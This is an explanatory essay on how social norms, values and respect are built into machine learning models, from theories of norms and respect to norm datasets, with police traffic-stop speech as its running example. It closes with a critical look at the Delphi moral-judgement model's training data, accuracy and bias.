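# How social norms and values are built into machine learning models of respect and social behaviour

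## Norms, values and respect, and how they enter a model

Some machine learning models rate how people treat one another. Websites use them to find abusive comments, and researchers use them to measure how police officers speak to the public. Every such model contains a standard of acceptable behaviour that people built into it, intentionally or not.

A police officer who has stopped a car can ask, "Could I see your license and registration, please?" or say, "Hand over your license and registration, bro." Nick Camp gives this pair in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) about traffic stops recorded by police body cameras. Both sentences ask for the same documents, but most English speakers will hear the first as more respectful. A model starts out with no such sense, so it needs some standard of respectful speech to score the two requests. That standard has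 to come from somebody, apply to some kind of situation and depend on something in the wording.

### When a rule is a social norm

No law requires officers to be nice, as Camp points out, so the rule that favours the polite request is an informal one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), worked out what it takes for such a rule to be a social norm. Her formal definition, in the chapter *The Rules We Live By*, concerns a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

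- **Contingency.** The person knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
- **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to follow R in those situations, on condition that he or she holds two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation: enough other people follow R. The other is a normative expectation: enough other people think one ought to follow it. For some people the second belief has to include sanctions, meaning that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

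Bicchieri expects what counts as "large enough" to differ from norm to norm, and each person has a private threshold for how many others must conform before conforming seems worthwhile.

The definition also allows a norm to exist without being followed. A norm exists if enough people would follow it given the right beliefs, but they follow it only when enough of them hold those beliefs. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. The norm of returning favours shaped their behaviour even though they avoided ever having to return one. Prohibitions are similarly hard to infer from behaviour. When people obey the rule against staring at strangers, an observer sees only people not staring, which looks the same as people having no interest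 in each other.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations with mixed motives, where each person has something to gain by breaking the rule but everyone does better if all keep it. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about their own payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations are met, ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. When two such people play, each does best by doing what the other does.

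Players do not know for certain what kind of player they face. To illustrate, if the norm follower's four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the follower's estimate of the chance that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth more when *p* is above one half. After meeting a defector, the follower lowers *p* and may stop cooperating. This fits the experiments Bicchieri cites, in which cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

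It isn't obvious that courtesy at a traffic stop meets this definition. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, which people follow because coordinating suits everyone. If an officer doesn't mind saying "please", the polite request may be only a convention. If the officer would rather be brusque, to save time or to show who is in charge, but holds back because colleagues and drivers expect better, it is a social norm in her full sense. She insists that the behaviour alone can't show which it is. Casual dress on Fridays is a fashion in one office, for example, while a street gang's dress code is a norm enforced by punishment. To find out whether courtesy is a norm, researchers would have to ask officers what they think their colleagues do, what they think others expect of them, and whether they would still be courteous if those beliefs changed. Transcript ratings can measure whether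 an officer's words fit a standard, but they don't provide this information, so they can't show that officers share a norm.

### Values, and the gap between private opinion and norms

A value is a standard of what is good or important that a person can hold whatever anyone else does. An officer who believes that every driver deserves courtesy, and would say "please" even if the other officers were bullies, is acting on a value. A colleague who says "please" because a sergeant reviews the recordings is following a norm of the kind that needs sanctions, although the transcript shows the same words in both cases.

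Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from habits and moral rules by whether a person follows them only on the condition that others do. She would keep brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, which makes it a habit, and she would refuse to kill even in a lawless world, which makes that a moral rule. In a footnote she concedes that moral commitments can also give way, citing the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. The distinction therefore depends on a person's attitude to a rule, and the same rule can be a social norm for one person but not for another. A norm can also become part of someone's values over time.

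The distinction matters to anyone who builds a model because it is easy to collect one thing and label it as the other. In the early 1970s, researchers in Oregon asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A data set of their own views would show complete acceptance and miss their belief that their peers were split. In Bicchieri's account, beliefs about others are what sustain a social norm. Her other example is the veil. Many women may dislike wearing it, but each may take the others' compliance for conviction, and so all of them comply. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which people privately agree but each believes he or she is the odd one out.

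Suppose a hundred people give their personal judgement of the two licence requests, without being asked what they think other people expect, and a researcher averages their ratings. The average is decent evidence of what that group approves of, if it is the right group and its members answer frankly.

### What people do and what they approve of

"The norm" can mean two things. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. People confuse the two because they usually coincide. Cialdini and colleagues looked for a setting where they differ and found one in littering, which hardly anyone approves of but which is common in some places.

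Their first experiment took place in a hospital car park. The researchers either cleaned the floor or littered it, and put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car. As 139 visitors walked to their cars, a member of the research team either dropped a handbill in front of them or just walked past. When the team member just walked past, 14% of visitors in the clean car park threw their own handbill on the ground, compared with 32% in the littered one. When the team member dropped a handbill, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 6% in the clean car park and 54% in the littered one. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same in all four groups, but they differed in the evidence of what people do there and in how much visitors noticed it.

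The widening gap was statistically significant, but the drop from 14% to 6% was not significant on its own. Neither was a similar dip in a second study at an amusement park, where 18% of visitors littered on a clean path, 10% on a path with one handbill, and about 40% on a path with eight or sixteen. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from a group that promotes reproducible research, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering. But even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more, so the dip deserves some suspicion. The distinction between the two kinds of norm doesn't depend on it.

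Bicchieri also uses the term "descriptive norm", but only for behaviour that people prefer to follow because others do, as with a fashion. Everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter, but this is not a norm, because each person would wear one whatever others did. Records of behaviour rarely reveal such preferences, so the looser sense, what is commonly done, fits most data better.

In a police department where curt requests outnumber polite ones, curtness is the descriptive norm, but the injunctive norm among the public, and perhaps among the officers too, may still favour courtesy. A model that learns from recordings how officers usually talk will treat "Hand over your license" as ordinary, while one that learns from people's ratings of the same recordings may rate it as less respectful. Both models have learned a norm of police speech, the first descriptive and the second injunctive.

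### Senses of respect

The word "respect" is as ambiguous as "norm". *Respect* (2003), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes respect as behaviour from respect as an attitude. A driver who keeps to the speed limit respects it, whatever they think of it. Respect for a person usually also requires an attitude that the behaviour expresses. If a teenager who despises adults is charming to a friend's parents in order to borrow the car, that is manipulation rather than respect on most philosophers' accounts.

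The philosopher Stephen Darwall drew the most influential distinction between kinds of respect as an attitude in 1977. *Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to some fact about the other party when deciding what to do, such as that they are a judge or simply a person, and acting within the limits that fact sets. *Appraisal respect* means thinking well of someone's character or conduct. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it and lose it. The distinction resolves an old puzzle about equal respect, since everyone can deserve equal recognition respect as a person while some people deserve more appraisal respect than others.

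The respect a driver is owed at a traffic stop is almost entirely recognition respect, the treatment due to any person. The officer knows almost nothing about the driver's character, and the little they do know, such as a broken tail light or a phone in the hand, counts against the driver. The officer can show recognition respect and still issue a fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think it more respectful to punish people for what they did than to treat them as if they were not responsible for it. A model that treated every penalty as a sign of disrespect would misrepresent the concept.

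Some critics say that Darwall's scheme leaves out awe, the feeling a person may have before something sublime. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, instead divides respect into hierarchical and egalitarian kinds. He argues that the hierarchical notion is more basic and that the egalitarian one arrived mainly with the Enlightenment, above all with Kant. The traffic stop involves both. The officer has authority over the driver, who may feel obliged to show deference, but the polite request treats the driver as an equal who could in principle be asked rather than ordered.

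Philosophers mostly care about the attitude of respect, but the sociologist Erving Goffman studied outward behaviour in the 1956 essay *The Nature of Deference and Demeanor*. Deference, in Goffman's sense, is the appreciation that one person conveys to another through small ceremonies such as greetings, titles, apologies and keeping a tactful distance. Demeanour is what people convey about themselves through bearing, dress and manner, such as that they are composed or well brought up. Goffman recognised that deference can convey more regard than a person feels. That makes the concept useful here, because an observer can see or hear deference without knowing what the officer feels.

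A transcript shows the verbal part of deference fairly well, because it records words such as "could I", "please" and "bro". It shows demeanour only in part, because it records word choice but not posture, face or voice. It is poor evidence of recognition respect, because a well-trained officer can say the right words while feeling contempt. It shows appraisal respect only if the officer praises or criticises the driver aloud.

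A model that reads only transcripts misses tone of voice, however good its labels are. In one of the stops that Camp describes, an officer told a young Black driver about a broken tail light by drawing out each syllable, as if to a child. In a transcript, the words "Your left rear tail light" look harmless. Camp's team also tested tone separately by filtering short clips of officers' speech so that listeners could hear the tone but not the words. Listeners still heard more respect, friendliness and ease when the officer was talking to a White man than to a Black man.

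### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a sentence, and returns a category or a score. We can write it as *f*(*x*), where *x* is the licence request and the result is, say, a number from 0 (disrespectful) to 1 (respectful). The model's weights are adjustable numbers that determine how the words in *x* affect the result. A simple classifier might have one weight per word, positive for "please" and negative for "bro". A large neural network has billions of weights, few of which have a meaning that a person could identify.

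The weights come from training. Developers assemble many example sentences, and people called annotators give each one a training label, the score that the model should produce. The training program runs a sentence through the model, measures how far the model's score is from the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The weights end up reflecting whatever in the sentences best predicts the labels, and no step includes the rule "be courteous". If the annotators marked "bro" down because they dislike slang, and not because it belittles a driver, the model will learn that pattern just as readily.

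Most developers now start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Fine-tuning means training that model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Its weights already encode a good deal about English, including that "please" tends to accompany requests, and the new labels adjust how the model uses that knowledge. Conditioning means giving the model an extra input *c* alongside the sentence *x*, so that the score becomes *f*(*x*, *c*). This input might be a written rule, a description of the setting or the background of the annotator whose rating the model should predict. The same weights can then produce different scores for the same request, depending on *c*.

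### Three routes for a norm

Social norms most often enter a model through its labels. Camp's team sampled brief exchanges from traffic stops, asked people to rate how respectful the officers' words were without telling them the driver's race, and trained a model to find the features of language associated with the ratings. The finished model therefore uses the raters' standard of respect, which depends on who they were, what question they answered and how the researchers combined conflicting ratings. The labels can also change depending on whether researchers word the question as one of fact or one of rule-breaking.

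Developers can also push a model towards a standard that the original examples don't contain by adding data or constraints of their own. Suppose raters score the polite request lower when it ends in "ma'am" than when it ends in "sir". A developer who thinks this is wrong can add examples in which both versions have the same high score, or change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the error on the labels, *E*. The developer can instead minimise *E* + *λG*, where *G* measures the gap between the scores of paired sentences and *λ* sets how heavily that gap counts. When *λ* is zero, the model is trained only to match the raters. As *λ* grows, the scores of paired sentences move closer together and agree less with the raters' scores, so the choice of *λ* determines how far the developer's norm overrides the raters'.

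The remaining route is instruction at the time of use, which is a form of conditioning. A user gives a language model the officer's sentence and a rule, for example that officers must phrase requests as questions and must not use informal titles, and asks whether the sentence complies. The standard is visible, unlike one spread over a million labels, and another department could easily substitute its own rule without changing the model's weights. But the model may not apply the rule fully, and may fall back on what it learned about politeness in training.

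### Reproducing patterns or stating what ought to hold

Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) name two approaches to machine learning in *Interpreting Social Respect*. A descriptive approach uses the training data as it is and reproduces the likely patterns in it. A normative approach adds data and constraints to define "the values we believe ought to hold".

Their example is online abuse. The Perspective API, a tool for moderating comments, returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 means high confidence that the comment is inappropriate. Much of the online text that contains words such as "gay" or "transgender" uses them to insult people. A model that reproduces this pattern can treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse, and it will then penalise people who use them to describe themselves. The problem arises because the data accurately record how people write online.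 One remedy is to add text with a different slant, such as the positive statements about their own identities that Hutchinson and colleagues gathered from members of marginalised groups.

The distinction is useful, but the label "descriptive" can mislead, because a descriptive approach to machine learning need not yield a descriptive norm in Cialdini's sense. When the training data are ratings of respect, the model reproduces the raters' pattern of approval and disapproval, which is an injunctive norm. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves reject the idea that learning from data is neutral about values. Leaving the data unchanged is also a decision about which standard the model will apply, though it is easier to make without noticing. Developers who take the normative approach make the decision explicitly, but they must then justify who counts as "we" in "we believe". In the licence example,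 "we" could be the police department, the city's drivers, or an engineer with no contact with either group.

Instructions given to a model at the time of use are only partly normative. Someone has written down what ought to hold, but a rule such as "address drivers courteously" leaves the model to work out what counts as courteous from patterns in the text and ratings it learned from.

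## Ways of writing social norms down as data

A norm written as a single sentence, such as "Officers should say why they stopped you", leaves out how many officers do so, how many people think they should, whether the rule still holds when the driver is bleeding, and what happens to an officer who ignores it. A model can't learn these distinctions if its data don't record them, so researchers have to decide which ones to include, and they have made quite different choices.

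### Separate slots for approval and frequency

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, record a norm in four slots, which together make up a norm frame. For the traffic stop, the entries might be:

- **Context:** *roadside*. This slot holds a location and can stay empty.
- **Behaviour:** *explaining the stop*.
- **Evaluation:** *obligatory*. The other basic values are optional and impermissible. Two wider values cover less definite cases: permissible (obligatory or optional) and omissible (optional or impermissible).
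- **Prevalence:** *sometimes*. The other basic values are continuously, often, rarely and never.

Olson and Forbus count a frame as an injunctive norm if its evaluation is obligatory or impermissible, and as a descriptive norm if its prevalence is often or continuously. The traffic-stop frame is therefore injunctive but not descriptive. Their example of how the two kinds of norm can differ is cheating, which is common even though most people condemn it. The traffic-stop frame has no slot for roles, so it can't show that the officer is the one who owes the driver the explanation.

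People teach the system by typing sentences. It fills the evaluation slot with "obligatory" for "should" and "must", "optional" for "may" and "can", and "impermissible" for "do not". Since teachers disagree, the system combines their statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence in which some belief can stay unassigned. Each statement assigns 0.9 to the value it expresses and leaves 0.1 unassigned. In Olson and Forbus's example about eating on a bus, the driver and a sign permit it, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. The combined belief is a little under 0.5 for optional, the same for impermissible, and about 0.04 for obligatory, so the disagreement remains visible. The weakness is that the system counts a norm as believed after a single unopposed statement, whoever made it.

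Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 teaching sentences, some of which they wrote themselves and others they simplified from etiquette books and websites. They mixed in 135 sentences that introduce no norm, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The system found all 100 norms and raised four false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) It then correctly answered all 94 questions about the sentences it had just processed. This shows that it read and recorded the norms accurately, not that they were worth learning. Olson and Forbus concede that their system would learn an outdated gender standard as readily as a rule against theft.

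### Rules in everyday sentences

A hundred sentences make a demonstration, but not a training set for a neural network. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, collected 292,000 short "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They gave crowd workers 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short stories. The workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Workers then labelled the rules with 12 attributes. If the situation were "being pulled over by an officer who won't say why", the main entries might look like this:

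| Attribute | What the worker records | Traffic-stop entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | A judgement of an action | "Officers should tell drivers why they stopped them" |
| Target | Who should heed the rule | The officer |
| Category | Morality, social norm, advice or plain fact | Social norm |
| Judgement | The rule's verdict on the action, from very bad to very good | Good |
| Agreement | The share of people who probably agree | About 75–90% |
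| Cultural pressure | From strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Pressure for |
| Legality | Legal, tolerated or illegal | Legal |
| Taking action | Whether the person is doing it in this situation | Explicitly not |

The agreement attribute comes close to Bicchieri's normative expectation, because the worker estimates what other people think. No attribute comes close to her empirical expectation. Forbes and colleagues link cultural pressure to descriptive norms, but they ask workers how far a culture encourages or discourages an action, which is approval in Cialdini's terms. The entries for a rule could therefore be the same whether every officer follows it or every officer ignores it.

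The labels also don't capture the word "should". The judgement scale puts "expected/OK" in the middle, between bad and good, and has no value for a duty. The legality slot doesn't record duties either. If a law required officers to explain the stop, the action would be "legal", as it would be without the law.

The 137 workers were 89% white, and almost all had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues trained language models available in 2020, including GPT-2 and T5, to write rules for new situations, and had people grade the output. T5's rules scored 2.77 out of 3 for relevance, against 1.20 for rules picked at random. The models were much worse at giving a rule the attributes requested. When the researchers asked the largest GPT-2 model for a rule with a given level of cultural pressure, its F1 score was 0.42, against 0.21 for random rules. For legality, its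 rules and the random ones both scored 0.74, probably because most everyday actions are legal. The collection later became part of the training data for Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions.

### Behaviour tied to a setting

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a waiter drinking soda to show that adding a detail can reverse a norm. Drinking soda while working is usually fine, and so is a waiter drinking soda, but a waiter who drinks soda while serving tables is doing something wrong. The paper's scheme borrows Goffman's picture of social life as theatre. Each record has a setting, an environment (such as the time of day or the noise level), and people's roles, personal attributes and behaviours.

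The annotators worked in the opposite direction from those of Social Chemistry. They started with a behaviour and a setting, and had to invent conditions under which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They joined conditions with AND and OR. For "explain the reason for a stop" on a street, one record could be:

- *Expected* when the person's role is police officer AND the other person's role is driver.
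- *Okay* when both of those hold AND the driver needs urgent medical help.

NormBank contains 155,000 social norms in 129 kinds of setting. GPT-3, a language model, proposed most of the roles and behaviours, and crowd workers in the United States wrote the conditions in 2022.

The three labels are the scheme's weak point. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" as "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", and "unexpected" covers both the forbidden and the improbable. In their examples, growing tomatoes in a freezing garden is unexpected because hardly anyone would try it, while a dentist spitting in the surgery is unexpected because it is disgusting. If everyone in a city thinks officers should explain a stop, but only three in ten officers do, an annotator who thinks of duty will choose "expected". One who thinks of frequency will choose "okay" at best, and both will have followed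 the instructions. A model trained on their labels can't distinguish the two meanings, whereas a norm frame would store both "obligatory" and "sometimes". Ziems and colleagues reasonably chose the language of expectation to describe social life without preaching, but their definition of "expected" still includes duty.

Ziems and colleagues' best fine-tuned classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.72 on combinations of setting and behaviour that were not in its training data. It is hard to know how good this score is, because outside evaluators judged only 55% of the human-written situations correct. They judged 61% of those written by a later version of GPT-3 correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in background. For example, one annotator knew a Cambodian New Year custom of honouring ancestors and another didn't. The double meaning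 of "expected" may also explain some of the disagreement.

### A norm as a hidden cause

All of these schemes need someone to put the norm into words, but a newcomer to a country often has to infer norms from other people's behaviour alone. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) treats the norm as a hidden variable *N* that either exists or doesn't. An actor may comply or not, and a judge who sees a violation may object or not. The actor and the judge each also have a private desire. Desires differ from person to person but the norm is shared, so the behaviour of several people provides evidence about the same *N*.

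Bayes' rule gives the probability of the norm after an observed action *A*:

P(*N* | *A*) = P(*A* | *N*) P(*N*) / [P(*A* | *N*) P(*N*) + P(*A* | no *N*) P(no *N*)]

Suppose a visitor thinks it equally likely that a police department does or doesn't have a norm of explaining stops. With the norm, 80% of officers would explain. Without it, 40% would, simply because they like to. The visitor then sees an officer give no reason. The probability of that is 0.2 with the norm and 0.6 without it, so

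P(*N* | no reason) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25.

Next, a sergeant rebukes the officer for not explaining. If the chance of a rebuke is 0.6 with the norm and 0.1 without it, the probability that the norm exists rises from 0.25 to (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75), or about 0.67. After seeing both the violation and the rebuke, the visitor has more reason to believe in the norm than at the start.

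Real rebukes are rarely so clear. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models pick up norms, notes that people mostly punish violations with silence, avoidance or signs of disapproval, which don't identify the broken rule. If the sergeant only frowns, the officer may have broken some other rule, such as one about parking. If the chance of a frown without the norm rises to 0.4, a frown raises the norm's probability only from 0.25 to 0.33.

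Tan and Ong asked 200 people in the United States about two stories, one about returning a tray in a restaurant and one about littering, rather than building a collection of norms. Some participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely a diner is to return the tray if the norm exists. Others estimated how likely the norm was after seeing what people did. Belief in the norm fell after a violation and rose again after a rebuke, as in the calculation above. In the littering story, predictions from a model in which norms affect both desires and actions correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements, against 0.77 for a model with desires alone. In the tray story both models reached 0.94, so the evidence that people need the idea of a norm comes mainly from the littering story.

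The method works worst for norms that people believe in but evade, a case Bicchieri's definition allows. With the numbers above, the probability falls below 0.04 after three officers in a row give no reason and nobody rebukes them, even if all three felt guilty.

### Norms written for each scenario

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read a scenario and write out the norms that apply to it, whatever the people in it are doing. Each norm in the training data appears in up to three kinds of scene. For the traffic stop, the officer would be walking towards the car in the first, explaining the stop in the second, and demanding a licence without explanation in the third. The right answer is the same norm in all three, so the model can't simply infer it from the behaviour. The model outputs a list of up to three plain sentences, which a second model uses to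 answer a user's question.

The training set has 1,290 examples built from 610 norms, which come from earlier data sets and span 124 countries and regions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and checked the scenes, so errors caused by its blind spots could remain in the data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers score the norms and the final answers separately. For NormScore, another language model rates the overall alignment between a generated norm and a reference norm from 0 to 4, and the researchers divide the rating by four. For the answers, Coverage is the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference norm, and Faithfulness is the average fraction of an answer's claims that match. An answer with four claims about local norms, one of which matches, scores 1 for Coverage and 0.25 for Faithfulness.

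On norms held out from training, the generator's NormScore was 0.83. The same model without the training scored 0.66, or 0.76 with three examples in its prompt. The generator's lead over the prompted model shrank to between 0.01 and 0.03 on two outside collections of cultural questions, and the prompted model scored higher on a set of everyday moral stories, 0.85 to 0.83. Giving a small model the generated norms raised its Coverage from 52% to 77% and its Faithfulness from 32% to 53% on SafeWorld, a set of questions whose proper answers depend on local norms.

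Two human annotators then graded answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions and confirmed the gain over answering without norms, at 22 points of Coverage. But norms from the untrained generator, given three examples, scored 75% Coverage against 73% for the trained one, a difference well within chance. So writing the norm out first clearly helps, but the benefit of special training is less certain. All these scores depend on the reference norms, and an answer that describes a different but equally accepted custom counts as a miss.

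### Exceptions, conflicts, enforcement and change

NormBank handles **exceptions** best, if an annotator thought of them. Ziems and colleagues admit that some situations need too many conditions for anyone to write down. The 2022 norm frame can vary a norm only by location, so it can't represent the case of the injured driver. A rule of thumb could include the exception in its wording, but the instructions to workers discouraged very specific rules. Tan and Ong's model would need a separate *N* for every kind of stop. NORMCRAFT can state an exception in a sentence, and its judge is told to consider missing conditions, but the format doesn't require the generator to include one.

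Conflicts between norms are harder to write down as data. Forbes and colleagues mention a person who wants to call the police on a neighbour, where a norm of reporting crime conflicts with a norm of staying friends with neighbours. Their collection includes both rules without ranking them. NormBank has no ranking either, and Zhang and colleagues list the lack of a ranking as one of NORMCRAFT's limitations.

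*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) sets out a logic for handling conflicts between norms. Two incompatible norms conflict directly if they apply to the same behaviour, and indirectly if one applies to a special case of the behaviour covered by the other. They intersect if the behaviours only partly overlap. For example, "tell drivers why you stopped them" and "never discuss an open investigation" intersect when the investigation is the reason for the stop. Designers of such systems usually prefer the norm that is more specific, more recent or backed by a higher authority. Olson and colleagues show that some apparent conflicts need no such preference. If you must cook on Monday, helping someone else cook can still be optional, because you can meet the obligation in other ways.

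**Enforcement** is almost absent from these schemes. Tan and Ong's model includes a judge, but has no variable for whether that person has any right to object. A driver, a colleague and a sergeant can all disapprove of an unexplained stop, but only the sergeant can discipline the officer. The only scheme with a slot for enforcement is in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a five-slot format for the written rules of institutions. The traffic-stop rule would apply to patrol officers (scope) whenever they stop a car (trigger) and require them to state the reason (norm). Body-camera footage would show whether they did (evidence), and a supervisor would review complaints (procedure). A rule fails the paper's check if it relies on evidence that no record contains. This format suits a police manual, but informal norms mostly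 work without records or procedures.

**Change over time** is a problem for most of the schemes. Social Chemistry and NormBank record norms at a single point in time, and Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly NormBank goes out of date. The 2022 norm frame can take in new statements, but Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, so a remark from ten years ago counts as much as one from today. Tan and Ong's *N* is fixed, and NORMCRAFT's generator keeps the norms of its training data until someone retrains it.

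In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) add time stamps to the norm frame, drop the prevalence slot, and let the context be any set of facts. A later statement can then override an earlier one or make an exception to it. They tested a chatbot on 1,536 artificial dialogues in which users gave and revised permission to share their preferences, and it responded correctly every time. The test covered only one type of action and one person's wishes at a time, not norms shared by a whole city. The system also uses norms only to block actions, so it reduces every obligation to a permission. For example, "officers must say why they stopped you" would become "officers may say why they stopped you", so an officer who gave no reason would break no rule.

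## Delphi, a model trained on crowd moral judgements, and the objections to it

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, opened a website where anyone could type in an action and get a short moral verdict from a model called Delphi. "Helping a friend" returned "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" returned "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* how they trained Delphi on crowd workers' judgements. They revised the paper in 2022 to answer critics and published a further version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Delphi turns annotators' approval into statements about what is right, and much of the dispute about it concerns that step.

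### The Norm Bank and the model

The Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, merges five earlier collections. Most items come from Social Chemistry, the collection of everyday rules of thumb. Moral Stories contains short narratives in which a character follows or breaks a norm. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts labelled for offensiveness. ETHICS contains everyday scenarios, chosen to avoid divisive cases, and Scruples contains pairs of actions to compare.

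| Collection | Items | Example of an input | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, free-form | 971,620 | "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" | "It's okay" |
| Social Chemistry, yes/no | 477,514 | "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" | "No, it's ok" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" | "It's fine" |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Two actions | Which is more acceptable |
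| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Posting a joke about beating cancer patients | "It's bad" |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | "I used the food with permission" | "It's good" |

The Norm Bank's total of about 1.7 million items overstates the number of separate human decisions behind it. The researchers turned each Social Chemistry rule into the action alone, the action with its situation, both of these as questions, the rule itself and a negated copy of the rule. This turned 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million items, or roughly five per rule. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of labels for those rules, so most rules had only one labeller. A "majority" in the Norm Bank therefore usually appears only when the model pools many similar items, because few questions were put to several people.

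In yes/no mode, Delphi agrees or disagrees with a statement. In free-form mode, it returns one of three classes (good, bad, or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's rude". The phrases for Social Chemistry items come from the crowd workers' own rules. For ETHICS and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the researchers wrote a list of phrases and picked from it to match the class.

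Delphi was built from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. A team that included three of Delphi's creators had already trained T5-11B further on common-sense questions to make a model called Unicorn, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. Training of this kind minimises −Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*), where *s* is a situation, *j* is the stored answer and *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. If 70% of the items about some kind of act have the answer "it's okay" and 30% have "it's rude", this sum is smallest when the model gives "it's okay" a probability of 0.7. A user who gets only the most probable answer sees "it's okay" and can't tell that 30% of the stored answers were "it's rude".

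### Accuracy

Delphi's headline score of 92.8% averages two results from human evaluation, 91.2% in free-form mode and 94.3% in yes/no mode. Each is the share of 1,000 answers that at least two of three crowd workers found plausible. Delphi matched the stored three-way class only 80.4% of the time. When the researchers merged "good" and "discretionary", the figure rose to 93.5%, so most errors confused those two classes. The yes/no task was easier because half the statements were negations made by a program, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

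The comparisons with other models are now out of date. GPT-3, which dates from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Both papers prominently contrast Delphi's 92.8% with GPT-3's 60.2%, but the two figures use different measures. GPT-3's averages automatic scores for the class (52.3% and 68.1%), whereas Delphi's averages human ratings. On the automatic measure Delphi would score about 95.8%, so the real gap was wider than the reported one. A gap was to be expected, since Delphi had trained on 1.4 million items from the same collections as the test. These scores measure agreement with one crowd's labels.

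A better test of generalisation used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding context to simple actions. Delphi's answer to "Ignoring a phone call from my friend" was "it's rude", but this changed to "it's ok" when the friend was someone "with whom I just had a fight". Delphi got 88.7% right, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%, when given three examples. The 16.1-point lead quoted in the papers is over GPT-3's weaker result with 30 examples.

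### Bias and inconsistency

To test Delphi for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every output that disagreed with a statement as bias. This happened for 1.3% of all the statements, 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as poor and homeless people, and none of those about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

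When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording could mean either the rights people are owed or the rights they have now, so a "no" about people from North Korea could reflect prejudice or an accurate description of life there. The 0.2% is probably the better estimate of prejudice, at least for the groups and rights tested.

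The team then trained a second version, Delphi+, on 78,131 additional queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Crowd workers corrected the original model's answers. The error rates fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. Here the developers added data to push a model towards a standard, although crowd workers still supplied the labels.

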